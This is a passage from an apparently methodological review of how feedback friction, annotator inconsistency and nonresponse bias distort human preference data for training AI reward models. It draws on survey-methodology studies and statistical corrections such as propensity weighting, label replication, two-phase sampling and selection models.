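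In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had formed on the spot, such as when a neutral reply about a celebrity could seem either balanced or evasive. This classification depends on the researchers' view of whether someone could plausibly have a preference. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

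In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and a rating of 0 to a reworded version. Among pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than less consistent annotators did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, as the first section described.

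In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues say that this filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. But in their analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the two groups of annotators. If the groups are about the same size, the overall average lies halfway between them, and removing the less consistent group would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

Part of the gap could come from the scale. An annotator who sees almost everything as harmful and rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will look consistent, because scores in that range can't be 15 points apart. Removing inconsistent annotators might therefore favour people with extreme views over people who make finer distinctions. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

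The study also didn't randomly assign people to short or long tasks, or to easy or demanding forms, so the results don't show that friction causes inconsistency. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, since some remained among people who had passed attention checks. A developer could test for fatigue by repeating some items within a few minutes and others several hours later, then comparing how often people changed their answers.

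Repeated items also show whether annotators change their labels more often in one direction. In the study of antithesis, the two annotators matched their own earlier labels on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. The first changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so those changes nearly cancelled out. In PluriHarms, by contrast, the less consistent annotators tended to see less harm.

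### When a few people make most of the labels

Paid labelling often has no fixed end, so people willing to keep going can supply much of the data. In the web-page experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, for example, 8% of workers supplied about half the judgments, averaging more than 11 times as many per person as the other workers.

Persistent annotators can change the result if their preferences differ from everyone else's. Suppose 100 people label pairs of answers, and eight of them supply half the labels. Those eight choose answer A 40% of the time, while the other 92 choose it 60% of the time. A then gets half the labels, but it would get about 58% if each person's preferences counted equally.

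The people who keep going are probably not a random sample. In the Croatian survey, people with above-median interest in the questions were about 40% less likely to quit. Others may continue because they need the money or have found a quick way to do the task. Persistent annotators may also have become more skilled with practice.

Fatigue is also harder to detect when a few annotators supply most of the labels. Labels after the 20th item come only from people who chose to do more than 20, so a change in the labels could mean that people got tired or that the mix of people changed. To separate these explanations, a researcher can compare the same annotators' early and late labels, on items in random order.

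Limiting how much each person annotates reduces both problems. Kern and colleagues let each person annotate up to 50 tweets, so nobody could supply more than about 0.1% of their 44,900 judgments. But order effects appeared even within that limit.

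## Designing collection so that effort distorts less

To keep effort from distorting preference data, developers can limit how much each person labels, change how much work each answer takes, change whom they ask for reasons, change how they pay people, or go back to users who stayed silent. Researchers have tested most of these remedies in surveys, but only a few in preference labelling.

### Making every answer take the same work

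When only one answer requires extra work, the direct remedy is to require the same work for every answer, or for none. If voters must comment when they choose "both bad", they should also have to comment when they pick a winner.

Two text boxes of the same size don't always take the same effort to fill, though, because quoting an error is easier than showing that an answer has none. Usually, it is easier to equalise the work by removing the extra work from the rating that takes more effort and collecting the details separately.

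Changing the question can also help. Beck and colleagues could have asked people in their emissions experiment to type the value they found in every table, and used software to compare it with the AI's figure. Accepting a wrong figure would then have saved no typing. Hiding the AI's figure would also stop people from simply agreeing with it. Eckman and colleagues report that when interviewers remind survey respondents of an earlier answer, respondents tend to say it still applies. But the developer would lose the time AI suggestions save.

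Some projects let some feedback take more effort than others, and pay extra for the harder kind. In the project described in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), reviewers check other people's descriptions of videos. They receive base pay if they find no errors, earn a bonus for fixing mistakes, and lose money if their own corrections are wrong. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes paying $5 for each annotation, then moving $3 from the original annotator to anyone who catches an error in it.

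Neither project tested its scheme against flat pay, and a bonus can be large enough to encourage false reports. If writing up an error takes five minutes, a reviewer who could earn $18 an hour elsewhere gives up $1.50 to do it. With a $3 reward and no penalty for false alarms, the reviewer gains by reporting anything that has a better than even chance of counting as an error. Such schemes also need someone who can decide what counts as an error, because on matters of taste they would pay reviewers to disagree.

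### Asking a random subset for reasons

A developer who wants reasons doesn't need one for every label. In 1966 the survey researcher Howard Schuman introduced "random probes", in which interviewers ask each person to explain a few randomly chosen answers (10 out of 200 in his study). *Random Probes of GSS Questions* (Smith, 1988) describes how the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used the method in 1984. Each person explained one answer, which produced about 55 to 65 explanations for each of the 25 questions tested.

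In preference labelling, the annotator would first choose an answer, and the software would save the choice and then, in perhaps one case in ten, open a text box for the reason. Writing the reason can't change the saved choice, and an annotator who refuses to write one still leaves a label. Annotators sometimes notice a real mistake while explaining themselves, so the software should let them record a second choice without overwriting the first.

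Asking people to explain only some of their choices saves a lot of time. If a choice takes one minute and explaining it takes five, a label takes six minutes when every choice is explained, but an average of a minute and a half when one in ten is. This also yields few explanations, and Smith warns that a small subsample can easily over- or underrepresent a theme, and that researchers can't use the explanations in most statistical analyses.

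Smith also used the explanations to check the answers. A research assistant read each explanation and guessed which option the person had picked. The guesses were right 87% of the time, the same rate as in Schuman's study, and wrong 4% of the time. In the other cases, the explanation was too unclear or the person couldn't give one. For a question about political ideology, only 55% of the guesses were right.

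A wrong guess doesn't always mean a careless answer, because the same reason can support opposite answers. When two people were asked whether they were afraid to walk alone at night, one was afraid because the streets were quiet, and the other was unafraid for the same reason. People can also give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, as the shoppers with the swapped jams did, so a right guess doesn't prove that the judgment was sound.

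Locking an annotator's choice before asking for reasons stops the explanation from changing that label, but annotators who expect a text box may still favour answers they can defend in later comparisons. To measure this effect, a developer needs to randomly assign some annotators to a control group that never has to give reasons.

Comparing the labels of annotators who must give reasons with those of a control group shows the combined effect of some people leaving and others judging differently. To separate the two effects, the developer can have both groups first judge a set of pairs without giving reasons. Suppose the control group chooses the shorter answer 60% of the time throughout. In the other group, the annotators who finish the task choose it 57% of the time in the first set and 52% once they have to give reasons. Of the eight-point difference between the groups, three points then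 come from who left and five from changed judgments.

Detecting a change from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 judgments in each group, and more if each person supplies many of them. A large labelling project could collect that many, and only one of the two groups would have to write anything.

### When to ask, and whether to offer a list

In *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, Hadler (2025) tested when and in what form to ask for an explanation. In this experiment, separate from Hadler's comparison of surveys with and without follow-ups, 2,184 members of a German online panel rated their life satisfaction, relationship satisfaction, and health. After each rating, they said which aspects they had considered.

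Half the participants got each follow-up question on the page after the rating. The others got all the follow-ups after the three ratings and ten unrelated questions. Within each half, some participants typed their answers into a text box and others ticked reasons on a list.

| | Text box, immediately | Text box, later | List, immediately | List, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable reason, life satisfaction | 20% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
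| No usable reason, relationship | 31% | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| No usable reason, health | 28% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| Named their relationship as a reason for their life satisfaction | 16% | 26% | 49% | 48% |
| Named their health as a reason for their life satisfaction | 41% | 38% | 64% | 58% |
| Seconds before starting to answer, life satisfaction | 9.7 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Seconds spent answering, life satisfaction | 20.9 | 22.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

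Waiting made people slower to start answering, presumably because they had to recall the rating. It also produced more unusable reasons, although the difference was statistically significant only for life satisfaction. More seriously, people who typed their reasons later were more likely to say their relationship had affected their life satisfaction, probably because they had just answered a question about the relationship. The question about health had no such effect.

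An annotator who explains a choice at the end of a batch could make the same mistake. After judging a pair in which one answer had a factual error, they might cite accuracy as the reason for an earlier choice they had based on tone.

Asking immediately has a different risk, because explaining one choice may affect the next. In Hadler's experiment, people who got the follow-ups immediately had explained one rating before the second question and two before the third, while the others had explained none. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. That is somewhat reassuring, but three questions about one's own life are weak evidence about someone who judges hundreds of pairs of answers.

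On the salary website Lohnspiegel, a text box beside the main question reduced the number of answers by a third, but paid panel members seem to tolerate one better. *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* reports an experiment in which 2,300 panel members explained their political opinions in text boxes on the same page as the question, together on the next page, or on separate pages. About 4% quit in each group, and the opinions were much the same. Having the boxes on the same page made people more likely to skip some of the main questions, but never by much more than one percentage point.

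Participants in the panel experiment received about one euro if they finished, so the placement of text boxes may matter more for volunteers than for paid annotators. Every participant was given text boxes, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have quit without them. Between 36% and 38% left at least one of the four boxes without a proper answer, wherever the boxes were placed.

Letting people pick reasons from a list largely solves the problem of empty comment boxes, spares people who find writing hard, and saves the developer from sorting written comments into categories. But lists and written comments don't collect the same information. In Hadler's experiment, three times as many people named their relationship when it was on a list as when they had to think of it themselves. The list may have reminded them of a real reason, or suggested one that only sounded sensible.

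*Open-ended versus Closed Probes* (Neuert, Meitinger and Behr, 2023) also found that the formats differed in the variety of reasons people gave, how many each person gave and how people interpreted the questions. A developer therefore can't compare reasons ticked for one model with reasons typed for another.

A sensible compromise is to collect free text from a small group first and turn the common reasons into a list. The reasons should appear in random order and include "other" and "overall impression", so that people with no particular reason don't have to invent one. The list should also contain as many reasons for preferring a short, plain answer as for preferring a long, detailed one. Otherwise annotators may learn from it which answers the developer expects them to like.

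Asking people to answer "yes" or "no" for each reason makes them consider the whole list, according to Eckman and colleagues, but it takes longer and may lead some to say "yes" too readily.

### Giving each person part of the form

A developer can also shorten a long form by giving each person a random part of it. The full InstructGPT screen had an overall mark and eleven yes/no questions for each answer, so a contractor judging nine answers could face 108 fields. If each contractor gave the overall mark and answered only three of the questions, chosen at random, nine answers would take 36 fields.

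Asking each person only a random subset of the questions reduces fatigue, so people are less tempted to skip fields or tick the same column all the way down. Because the subset is random, the questions a person isn't asked cause no bias.

This approach is less precise. Each yes/no question gets 27% as many answers, which makes its random error about 1.9 times as large. Only about 5% of contractors would answer any given pair of questions, so it would be hard to tell whether the AI responses they called harmful were also the ones that ignored the instruction. A developer who needs to compare answers to particular questions can keep those questions together.

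The evidence for splitting preference forms is indirect. Random probes work on the same principle, and experiments that randomised the order of survey questions show that people skip more questions as they tire. But shortening the Austrian survey didn't clearly improve its answers, so a developer should test whether the shorter form produces better labels before accepting fewer labels.

### Warning people who rush

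Software can detect when someone answers too quickly to have read the question. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested a warning in six web survey experiments. The warning appeared when a person spent less than 0.35 seconds per word on a question. It said that they had answered very quickly and asked whether they wanted to go back and reconsider.

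Without a warning, between 37% and 85% of people rushed at least one of seven questions. Among those who rushed, the warning reduced the number of rushed questions by 10% to 24%. A single warning worked about as well as repeated ones, and very few people quit.

Slower answers weren't generally better, though. In the one experiment with correct answers, which used simple arithmetic and probability questions, 22.6% of people who could receive warnings got at least six out of seven right, compared with 22.0% of the others. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 22.2% among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree. Conrad and colleagues argue that the questions were hard enough for this group to benefit from more effort, but not too hard. The most and least educated groups did slightly worse with warnings, but those differences could be due to chance.

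In the same experiment, half the participants were asked at the start to promise to read each question carefully, and 99% agreed. This group rushed 2.0 questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. This time accuracy improved among people with a bachelor's degree, from 26.8% to 38.8%, but not clearly in the other education groups. The evidence is patchy, but asking for a promise takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying.

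The time limit would need adjusting for chatbot answers. An average sample in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has about a thousand words, which would take nearly six minutes at 0.35 seconds per word, but an annotator may reasonably decide sooner if one answer is clearly bad. The limit should also be the same whichever answer the annotator picks, or the warning will make one choice more trouble than the other.

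### Pay, clear rules and hidden test questions

Paying people can reduce selection bias by attracting those who wouldn't judge answers out of interest alone. It's less certain whether extra pay also makes annotators more careful. The bonus Beck and colleagues offered didn't improve accuracy, but *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that a financial incentive raised accuracy by two percentage points.

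Clear rules improved accuracy more than money did in that experiment, both in the raw averages and in the paper's statistical model. Annotators with clear rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with only general standards. The model puts the effect of rules at 24 points, much more than the gap between these averages. Rules suit questions with correct answers, but when people judge which poem is better, strict rules may make them agree by replacing their preferences with the developer's.

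A bonus can reward accuracy only if the developer can measure it. One way to measure it is to mix golden questions, which are test items with known answers, into the real work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme that pays a bonus to annotators who do well on these questions.

In one version of their model, effort is a number θ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. An annotator who makes full effort picks an answer that scores two points higher 88% of the time. At half effort this falls to 73%, and with no effort the choice is random.

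The company can't see θ, so it tests annotators with golden questions. Adding more questions removes luck from the result only slowly, because annotators respond to the test. If careful work almost guarantees the bonus, they can relax a little and still expect to pass. The company then has to set the pass mark close to the level of effort it wants, where luck still matters. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best such scheme, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces it only about 4.5-fold.

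They conclude that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the other items. They used a reward model to find pairs in which people would almost certainly prefer one answer. They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half the participants, the tests were golden questions. The others got the same two pairs with an added instruction, such as "please select Response 2", that made the test obvious.

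People who passed the golden questions were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, and people who failed them were right on 81.1%. For the obvious tests, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The golden questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but with only 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Because everyone could earn a bonus, the experiment shows how well the tests detect careless work, not whether the bonus reduced it.

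Golden questions can introduce a bias of their own. In the model, low effort only makes choices more random, but real annotators may save effort by picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is correct in most golden questions, annotators who do this will pass. The shorter answer should therefore be correct in some of them.

A strict pass mark can also exclude careful people who have unusual tastes. A careful annotator who agrees with each golden answer 95% of the time has a 90% chance of matching two out of two, but only a 36% chance of matching 20 out of 20. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the questions that the reward model picks. Before discarding the labels of people who fail, a developer should also check whether those people tend to prefer a particular kind of answer.

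### Following up a sample of silent users

Two-phase sampling follows up a random sample of the users who don't respond, which recovers opinions that the remedies above miss. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted extract from their 1946 paper, Hansen and Hurwitz (2004) work out how many questionnaires to mail and how many nonrespondents to interview in person to reach a given precision at the lowest cost.

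In the earlier example of 1,000 users, answer A gets only 33% of the 18 volunteers' labels, although 60.5% of the 982 silent users prefer it. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the silent users at random, shows them the same two answers again and pays them to choose. If they all respond, about 60.5% should choose A.

The developer then combines the two groups according to their true sizes:

A's share = (18 × 33.3% + 982 × 60.5%) / 1,000 = 60%

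Each follow-up judgment counts 9.82 times, because 100 people represent 982. With a sample this size, chance would typically shift the result by about 4.5 points either way, compared with the 27-point error in the volunteers' labels. At the earlier estimate of 28 cents per choice, the follow-up would cost about $28, plus the cost of reaching people.

The follow-up must go to the users who gave no feedback, because outside annotators didn't write the prompts and might have different tastes. It should also use the same question and the same answers. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from differences in the form.

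*Sample survey theory and methods* points out that the method assumes everyone, or nearly everyone, in the second phase responds. The US Census Bureau has come close to this by visiting people's homes. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) reports that trials of a large national survey reached a weighted response rate of 95.9% by following post and telephone calls with visits to a sample of the remaining households. In two other American surveys, only about 40% of the people followed up took part.

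Refusals don't matter if they are equally common on both sides, but they can bring back much of the bias if they aren't:

| Who responds to the follow-up | A's share in the follow-up | A's share after combining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 40% of each side | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 30% of those who prefer A, 50% of those who prefer B | 47.9% | 47.6% |

In the last row, the result is closer to the truth than the volunteers' 33%, but B still wins. The developer can't tell from the labels which row applies.

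The volunteers' labels alone leave A's true share anywhere between 0.6% and 98.8%, but even an incomplete follow-up of the silent users narrows that range. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people followed up respond, and 24 of them choose A. Ignoring sampling error, A's overall share is about 24% if the other 60 all prefer B, and about 83% if they all prefer A. Because nonresponse still leaves such a wide range, money may be better spent on persuading 50 people to respond than on sending 500 invitations that most people ignore.

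The 2004 General Social Survey shows that people who respond only after a follow-up can differ from the rest. After about ten weeks, survey staff pursued only a random half of the people who hadn't yet responded. Those who then took part were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree, a full-time job and a high income, and to be Democrats. They didn't differ significantly by sex or race, so a developer who had compared only those two would have missed the other differences.

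### What a dataset should report

Other researchers can look for these distortions only if developers publish how they collected the labels. Eckman and colleagues recommend releasing the instructions, including examples and test questions, along with the wording of the prompts and information about the labellers. To show the effects of friction, a dataset also needs records of the judgments it doesn't contain:

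| What to report | What it helps others check |
|---|---|
| How many people were invited, or how many answers had a feedback button | The response rate, and how large the selection bias could be |
| How many people started and finished, for each version of the form | Whether a longer form or a required reason made people quit |
| Skips, ties and "don't know" answers, for each type of item | Whether hard or close comparisons are missing |
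| Time spent on each item, and its place in the session | Rushing and fatigue |
| Number of labels from each annotator | Whether a few people supplied most of the data |
| Screenshots of every screen | The layout, the order of the options and the size of any text box |
| Which answers triggered extra work | Whether people could save effort by giving a false answer |
| Pay, bonuses and reasons for rejecting labels | Which judgments annotators had a reason to give or avoid |

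In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research launched a similar scheme for pollsters. Its members agree to disclose their question wording, recruitment methods and weighting. Eckman and colleagues report that polling firms in the scheme have been more accurate than those outside it. They think willingness to disclose is a sign of good work, so joining wouldn't necessarily make a poor firm better.

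Detailed timings and mouse movements can reveal personal information about annotators, so developers may need to publish some records only as totals. They should still decide what to log before collection starts, because they can't reconstruct skips and abandoned forms from the finished labels.

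## Correcting the data statistically

Collecting judgments again is often too expensive, so a developer may try to correct the labels it already has. Every correction relies on an assumption about the missing or false judgments, and if that assumption is wrong, the corrected data can be less accurate than the raw labels.

### Weighting labels by response propensity

Inverse propensity weighting counts each label as one divided by the response propensity of the person who gave it. A label from a user with a 1% chance of responding stands for 100 users: the one who responded and 99 like them who didn't. With p for the propensity behind each label, the corrected share is:

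A's share = (sum of 1/p over the labels for A) / (sum of 1/p over all labels)

In the example of 1,000 users, those who prefer answer A respond 1% of the time and those who prefer answer B respond 3% of the time. The six labels for A count as 100 each, for a total of 600, and the twelve labels for B count as 33.3 each, for a total of 400. A's share rises from 33% to its true value of 60%.

A developer can use the same weights to train a reward model by multiplying each label's influence on training by its weight. Counting labels for A three times as heavily adds log 3, or 1.10, to the gap the model learns. That moves the gap from −0.69, which ranks B higher, to the true 0.41.

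Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / (6 × 100² + 12 × 33.3²), or about 13.6, so the 18 weighted labels give about as much precision as 13.6 equally weighted ones. If chance had produced five labels for A and thirteen for B, A's corrected share would have been 54%.

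The method also requires the true propensities, or at least their ratio. A developer who assumed that B's supporters were twice as likely to respond, instead of three times, would estimate a tie, and one who assumed four times would estimate that 67% prefer A. If nobody who prefers A responds, there are no labels favoring A to weight up.

### When weighting by age or country fails

Developers don't normally know which silent users prefer A, but they may know every user's age or country, and can give more weight to responses from groups that respond less often. This works if, within each group, the people who respond have the same preferences as those who stay silent, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random".

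Suppose 400 of the 500 younger users prefer A, but only 200 of the 500 older ones do. The table compares two reasons why users might not give feedback.

| | Silence depends on age | Silence depends on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Response rates | 1% if younger, 3% if older | 1% if they prefer A, 3% if they prefer B |
| Younger users' labels | 4 for A, 1 for B | 4 for A, 3 for B |
| Older users' labels | 6 for A, 9 for B | 2 for A, 9 for B |
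| A's raw share | 50% | 33% |
| A's share after weighting by age | 60% | 38% |

Weighting by age removes the whole bias when silence depends on age, but less than a fifth of it when silence depends on preference. *Correcting for Survey Nonresponse Using Variable Response Propensity* (Peress, 2010) notes that, in general, such weights can correct only for characteristics that the analyst observes and whose distribution in the population is known.

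*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tests how well weighting works in practice, using a 2020 Norwegian survey about the first COVID-19 lockdown. Of the people invited online, 47% completed the survey. Government records gave the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never replied. The survey also randomly varied people's chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110.

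Among people with the best chances of winning, those who took part had earned 30% more before the lockdown than the population as a whole. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial bias and sometimes increased it. The true figure for job losses was 9.1%, which the raw answers from this group overstated by 2.1 percentage points and the weighted answers by 4.6. Machine-learning versions of the weights didn't remove the bias either.

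### Copying labels from under-represented groups

Weighting by group can still help when the groups really do explain who is missing. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, propose a simple way to do it for training data, which is to copy labels. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, and it has three steps:

1. Sort the annotators into groups, and divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators. The result is the group's weight.
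2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, chosen to bring them close to useful whole numbers.
3. Round the weights, and include each label that many times.

They tested PAIR in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to compare screen layouts. Half of the simulated population was strict and half was lenient. For each tweet, they used the share of 12 real annotators who had called it offensive as the starting probability of an "offensive" label. They raised that probability by 5 to 30 percentage points for strict annotators, lowered it by the same amount for lenient ones, and then drew labels at random.

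A balanced dataset had six strict and six lenient labels per tweet. Deleting three of the strict labels left strict annotators with a third of the labels, though they made up half of the population. Their weight was therefore 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5, and the lenient annotators' weight was 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gave 2 and 1, so every strict label appeared twice.

The researchers trained a language model on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of the original annotators who had called each tweet offensive. The unbalanced data made these predictions worse, and the error grew as the gap between the two groups widened. Copying the strict labels brought the error back to about the level seen with the balanced data.

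The models' yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate on all the datasets, because a probability can be far off without changing the yes-or-no answer. Checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Reward models are probably more vulnerable to it than classifiers, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the score and not just which answer scores higher.

PAIR helped with hate speech, which was rare in the data, only on tweets that had divided the original annotators. The simulation also favoured the method, because annotators differed systematically only in being strict or lenient, and the researchers knew who was strict and who was lenient. In a real project, the developer has to guess which characteristics matter, and annotators don't always report theirs accurately. Copying labels also adds no new opinions, so copying those of three unusual annotators would just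 double their influence.

In the talk *High Quality Training Data for AI Models*, Eckman (2025) listed two questions that still need research: how to use weights in training, and which population to weight to. For a chatbot, the population might be all its users or only those who use it for a particular kind of work, and the choice could change which answer the weighted data favor.

### Estimating quality from sparse thumbs

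Morandi and Viswanathan tackle the harder case, in which satisfaction itself affects who responds. Their software sorts conversations into topics and counts the conversations, thumbs up and thumbs down in each. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy the user, r the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and k the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to leave one:

thumbs-up rate = q × r

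thumbs-down rate = (1 − q) × k × r

There are two equations and three unknowns, so the counts alone can't determine q, the share of users who are satisfied. Suppose a topic has twice as many thumbs down as thumbs up. Then q is 33% if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, 56% if dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to respond, and 70% if they are 4.6 times as likely.

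The researchers fill the gap with priors, which are assumptions about how plausible different values are before seeing the data. Their priors are centred on 7% for r and 2.5 for k, with about two-thirds of the probability for k between 1.4 and 4.6. The model is hierarchical, so its estimates for topics with few ratings also draw on data from other topics. It then averages across topics, weighting each by its number of conversations, not by its number of ratings. The model assumes that ratings are sincere and that, within a topic, only satisfaction affects who responds.

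They tested the method with the simulated ratings described earlier, which came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

| Dissatisfied users' greatest advantage in response rate | Plain average | Propensity weighting by topic | Model with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
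| 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model's error was between 4 and 13 points in every test. The range of 25 to 43 points given earlier for the plain average's error comes from the paper's abstract, but the detailed results for the same tests start at 2.5. When satisfaction didn't affect who responded, the plain average was much more accurate than the model, because the model's priors corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

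The estimates were also imprecise. In the test with a tenfold advantage, the model gave a 95% range of 38% to 72%, so the chatbot could satisfy most users or fewer than half. The software couldn't assign 49% of the conversations to a topic and dropped them, so the results describe only the rest.

The simulation also suited the priors. It drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, so their average was 7%, the centre of the prior for r. The error could be much larger for a company whose users behave differently.

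Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set the priors from their own rating counts, assuming for this purpose that half of the answers are good. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down, this gives r = 10% and k = 2, and putting those values into the two equations gives q = 50%. The counts can't move the estimate away from the starting assumption, because they already fit it perfectly. Wide priors don't change this, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that they keep the method from being circular. The method could still detect a later change in quality, but to estimate the level itself, the company needs outside evidence about who responds, such as a two-phase follow-up of silent users.

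### Learning from answers that nobody copied

Wang and colleagues face a similar gap when they train a reward model on whether users copy an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, divides answers into four groups, according to whether the user is satisfied and whether the user is inclined to act:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies the answer | Doesn't copy |
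| Dissatisfied | Doesn't copy | Doesn't copy |

A copy places an answer in the first group, but an answer that nobody copied could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM therefore trains two predictors. One estimates s, the probability that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. The chance that a user who didn't copy an answer was satisfied anyway is then:

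s × (1 − t) / (1 − s × t)

In the earlier example, factual answers satisfy 60% of users, and half of those satisfied users copy the answer. Conversational replies satisfy 90%, but only 5% of those satisfied users copy the reply. The formula gives a 43% chance that a user who didn't copy a factual answer was satisfied, and a 90% chance for a conversational reply. During training, an uncopied conversational reply therefore counts as 90% of a positive example and 10% of a negative one. When copied answers are included as fully positive examples, the weighted data matches the true satisfaction rates of 60% and 90%.

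Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a demanding condition, because the data record only how often users copy, which is s × t. A copy rate of 4.5% could mean that 90% of users are satisfied and 5% of them copy, or that 5% are satisfied and 90% of them copy. The model would fit the data equally well if its two predictors were swapped. The derivation also assumes that every copy means approval and that, for a given prompt and answer, satisfaction and the inclination to act are independent.

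In experiments on three rating datasets with simulated copying, ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels. A model that treated every uncopied answer as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55%, and the best of the rival methods explained 28%, 48% and 75%. A chatbot trained with ImplicitRM's rewards responded safely to 92.6% of the harmful requests in a test set called HarmBench, compared with 83.8% for a chatbot whose reward model treated uncopied answers as bad.

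In the simulation, users' inclination to act depended on whether an answer was good, not on its topic. The results show that allowing for satisfied users who don't copy helps, but the simulation didn't test the case that motivates the method, in which people copy facts but rarely copy conversation.

### Changing the friction at random

A developer can get evidence about users who don't give feedback by changing how much effort feedback takes. If the software randomly assigns users to a short or a long feedback form, the two groups should have the same preferences on average. Any difference between their recorded preferences must come from who responded or from how the form affected their answers.

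Selection models use this kind of evidence. The best-known one, which the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s, has one equation for whether a person responds and another for what the person would answer. It allows the hidden influences on whether people respond to be correlated with the hidden influences on their answers. Estimating that correlation reliably requires an instrument, which is a variable that changes who responds but not what people think. A random change in friction can serve as an instrument, as long as both forms ask the question in the same way.

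Suppose 1,000 users see each form:

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 150 | 300 |
| Labels for B | 200 | 300 |
| A's recorded share | 43% | 50% |

A's share rises when responding gets easier, which suggests that A's supporters are more reluctant to respond. To estimate the true share, the developer can assume that the short form multiplies everyone's odds of responding by the same factor. If 600 users in each group prefer A, the odds for A's supporters rise from 150:450 to 300:300, a factor of three. The odds for B's 400 supporters rise from 200:200 to 300:100, also a factor of three. The factors are equal only if the true share is 60%; if 500 users preferred A, for example, they would be 3.5 for A's supporters and 2.25 for B's.

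*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) applies a model of this type to a 2019 American survey. Half of the 3,573 panel members got the political questions in the usual way, and 61% of them answered the question about whether they would vote. The other half first chose whether to discuss politics, sports, films or health, and only 22% of them answered the voting question. Of all who answered, 77% said they were absolutely certain to vote. Ordinary weighting reduced this to 75%, while Bailey's model put it at about 57%, which he considers closer to typical turnout.

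The model depends on the change in friction having the same effect on people whatever their answer. Bailey warns that if it doesn't, the corrected estimate can be worse than one from ordinary weighting. People who are certain to vote are probably also more willing to choose politics over sports, so his own survey may have this problem, in which case the model would correct too much.

Friction in feedback could easily make the assumption false. In the earlier example about strength of feeling, switching from a five-second button to a one-minute form lost four-fifths of the respondents who preferred A but only half of those who preferred B. A developer who applied the equal-factor assumption to those labels would conclude that about 98% of users prefer A. The true figure is 60%, so the corrected estimate would be further off than the uncorrected 33%.

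Dutz and colleagues found a real example of this error. Before the lockdown, 57% of Norwegian adults were employed, compared with 65% of those who completed the survey. A Heckman model that used the random prizes as its instrument estimated the rate for all adults at 83%, which was further from the true rate than the uncorrected survey figure.

The model failed because people had different reasons for not responding. The prizes attracted people who were more likely to have a job than those who took part without a prize, so the model predicted that people who still hadn't responded tended to have jobs too. But those who responded only after a later reminder were less likely to be employed. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never noticed it. When they allowed for both possibilities, their estimates came closer to the truth. A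 chatbot developer might similarly need to vary both how noticeable the feedback button is and how long the form takes.

An instrument also has to change the response rate substantially. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) considered four random features of a survey as instruments, including an advance postcard and whether a cash payment was visible. Together these had no detectable effect on who responded, so the paper used records of repeated contact attempts instead.

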